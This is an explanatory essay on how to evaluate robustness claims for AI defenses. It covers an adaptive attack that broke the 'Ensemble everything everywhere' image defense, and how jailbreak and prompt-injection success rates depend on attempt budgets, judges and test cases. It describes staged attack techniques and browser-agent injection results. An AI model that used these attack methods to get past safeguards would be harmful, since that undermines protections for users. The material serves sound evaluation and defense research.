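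This comparison is much less useful for text, where black-box attacks often beat gradient attacks. A better baseline for a jailbreak is the plain request, sent as many times as the attack sends its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful. An earlier study's best jailbreak had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap doesn't establish that the jailbreak added anything. If an attack does worse than the plain request, as some did in the MLCommons results, its success rate is weak evidence of how well the model resists better attacks.

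### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A recent image defense shows how these checks work together. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. This result was comparable to those of the best models on RobustBench and required no adversarial training.

The defense copies the image at four resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and color changes, and feeds all the copies to one network. It takes predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often doesn't fool earlier ones. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. In the released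 code, a class's final score is its third-highest remaining value, so one fooled layer can't decide the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also based an argument for robustness on what the attacks looked like. Attacks on most classifiers look like noise, but attacks on this one often produced recognizable features of the target class. They hypothesized that a model whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust.

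In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its released code. Their model was smaller than the best one in the original paper and scored 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then ran the planted-attack test with the original evaluation code, which found the planted example only 60% of the time. This result showed, before anyone had broken the defense, that the evaluation was too weak.

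A plot of the loss around one image helped to explain the failure. The surface was full of spikes, so an attack that followed the gradient kept getting stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother. Zhang and colleagues built their attack in stages:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Robust accuracy | Problem that the change addressed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | Too few steps to make progress despite the noise |
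| Attack a copy without CrossMax, then transfer the images | 32.6% | CrossMax made the gradients misleading |
| Average the gradient over several random runs | 27.5% | The gradient changed each time the model ran |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | The search was still too weak |

The second change required understanding the defense. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, and the attack then worked reliably on the altered model. This alone didn't show that the original defense was weak, because CrossMax might have been what made it robust. They then tried the images that fooled the altered model on the original. Many still worked, which showed that CrossMax had done more to keep the attack from finding weaknesses than to remove them.

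The size of each drop in accuracy depends on the order of the changes. Averaging the gradients lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, but the drop might have been much larger or smaller if this change had come first. The results also come from only 100 images, so the final figure could easily be several points off. A second attack, based on APGD, lowered accuracy to 13.8%, and counting an image as broken if either attack worked lowered it to 10.9%. The two attacks used some of the same ideas, so their similar results are modest evidence that a stronger attack would not lower accuracy much further.

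The defense had some robustness, since an ordinary classifier scores zero, but its 11% is far below the 44% of an adversarially trained model from 2018. RobustBench's rule against randomized models would have excluded the defense and, in this case, kept a misleading score off the leaderboard.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of the critique reported that the defense's robustness was close to zero, which was also wrong. Its attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. The code limited each round's change to 8/255 from that starting image, when it should have measured the change from the original photograph. After *k* rounds, the total change could reach *k* × 8/255, or 160/255 after all 20.

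Stanislav Fort, who helped design the defense, found the error when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 (out of 255) after the first four rounds. The researchers promptly acknowledged the mistake, and the table above comes from their corrected version.

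A check inside the attack code might not have caught this mistake. The function that ran each round did enforce the limit, but relative to the wrong image. Zhang and colleagues now recommend two separate scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the final images. The second loads those images along with the original data and the original defense, and does nothing except evaluate them:

```python
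def verify(defense, dataset, saved, eps=8/255):
    wins = 0
    for i, (image, label) in enumerate(dataset):   # untouched originals
        attacked = saved[i]
        assert abs(attacked - image).max() <= eps + 1e-6
        assert attacked.min() >= 0 and attacked.max() <= 1
        wins += defense(attacked) != label
    return wins / len(dataset)
```

The second script should share no code with the attack, because otherwise it may contain the same bug. For a randomized defense, it should run several times and report the average.

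The same rule works for language models if the attack saves its whole record. A separate script can count the messages, confirm that the system prompt is unchanged, and check that attacker text appears only where the threat model allows it. It can then resend the saved prompts to the defended system. Since random sampling can make a working prompt fail on the second try, the report should give both the original result and how often it repeats.

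Fort raises the problem that if a permitted change alters what people see, the model's answer may not be an error, and no script can settle whether it does. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled a version of the defense within the correct limit. Given a short list of classes, most people made the same mistakes as the model, such as calling a house a road. Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence that this is common, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of their own successful perturbations didn't look like anything. Evaluators should still look at a sample of successes before counting them.

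### When two success rates can be compared

The 61.8% and the 11.3% are comparable because they describe the same model under the same limit, and only the attack changed. Published ASRs usually differ in more than the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison between two ASRs is valid if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate.

A published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B fails the first condition. It reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation tried 49 sampling settings, took eight replies with each, and counted a success if the most promising of the 392 replies was harmful. GCG got one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply each time, at least one of 392 replies will be harmful 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is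 better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the different strings it produces during its search.

They also reran the experiment to see whether the sampling settings themselves weakened the model. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20% under most settings. But more random settings helped an attacker who had 49 tries, because they gave more of the requests at least a small chance of working.

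The second condition fails when the test requests don't match the stated goal. One study reported that jailbreaks got GPT-4 to break OpenAI's rules on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A comparison between two systems can also fail because of the judge, even when the same judge scores both. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' results, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

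*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they performed only slightly better than chance. That finding needs some care. The human labelers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges would look better on a full set of replies. But the flagged replies are the ones that determine an ASR, and in one set of tests the errors reversed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR and the lowest one after this correction:

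corrected ASR = measured ASR × precision

Here, precision is the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. An attack that produces thousands of replies gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. The correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, so it can make the success rate too low.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If a quarter of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged reply has a 25% chance of being a real success, while five have a 76% chance of including at least one. Adding more judges helped less because they often made the same mistakes. People should therefore label a sample from each combination of target and attack, since a judge that works well on one model may not work on another.

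### What a result should state

*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, recorded each attack result with its target, judge, access and attempt budget where these were available, and avoided comparing numbers across papers whose protocols differed too much. A report on a robustness test needs those four items and several more:

- The system: model version, settings, system prompt, active safeguards and test date.
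- The cases: how many there were, how the evaluators chose them and what counted as a success.
- Access: what the attacker could read, write and change, and what they knew about the defense.
- Interaction: the number of turns, what each side remembered, when it was reset and what feedback the attacker got.
- Budget: the unit, the cap, the ASR at several points and whether it was still rising at the end.
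- Adaptation: what the attackers changed for this defense, and how long they worked on it.
- Scoring: the judge, its error rates on this target and attack, and how several attempts became one result.
- Checks: the ASR without the defense, and the result of any planted-attack test.
- Gaps: the lines of the threat model that the harness excluded or distorted.
- Usefulness: how well the system did its ordinary work with the defense switched on.

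The number of cases matters most when the ASR is zero. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved the problem. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of some larger set, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. That limit accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios, but not for better attacks.

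### Rewriting "1% attack success"

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a 1% success rate for prompt injection attacks against Anthropic's browser agent, and added that this was still a meaningful risk. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal test of the older Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the browser extension's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

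The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that worked, but the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in 76% of environments. If a few environments were much weaker than the rest, the attacker would succeed at least once in far fewer of them overall.

A bounded version of the claim would be:

In an internal test of Anthropic's browser extension with its improved safeguards, 1.4% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker could act only through content that the agent read, had 100 attempts per environment, and adapted by trying and combining techniques already known to work. The figure is a rate per attempt, not the share of environments in which an attack eventually succeeded. It doesn't cover new techniques, longer campaigns, or the same model without these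 safeguards.

The last exclusion matters to anyone who builds on the model because most of the improvement came from safeguards in the extension. A company that uses Claude Opus 4.5 in its own browser agent would be closer to the 8.0% figure, and would have to run its own test to find out how close.

The full claim is too long for a headline, but a shorter version can still give the unit and the budget, such as "1.4% of attempts succeeded, with 100 attempts per environment".
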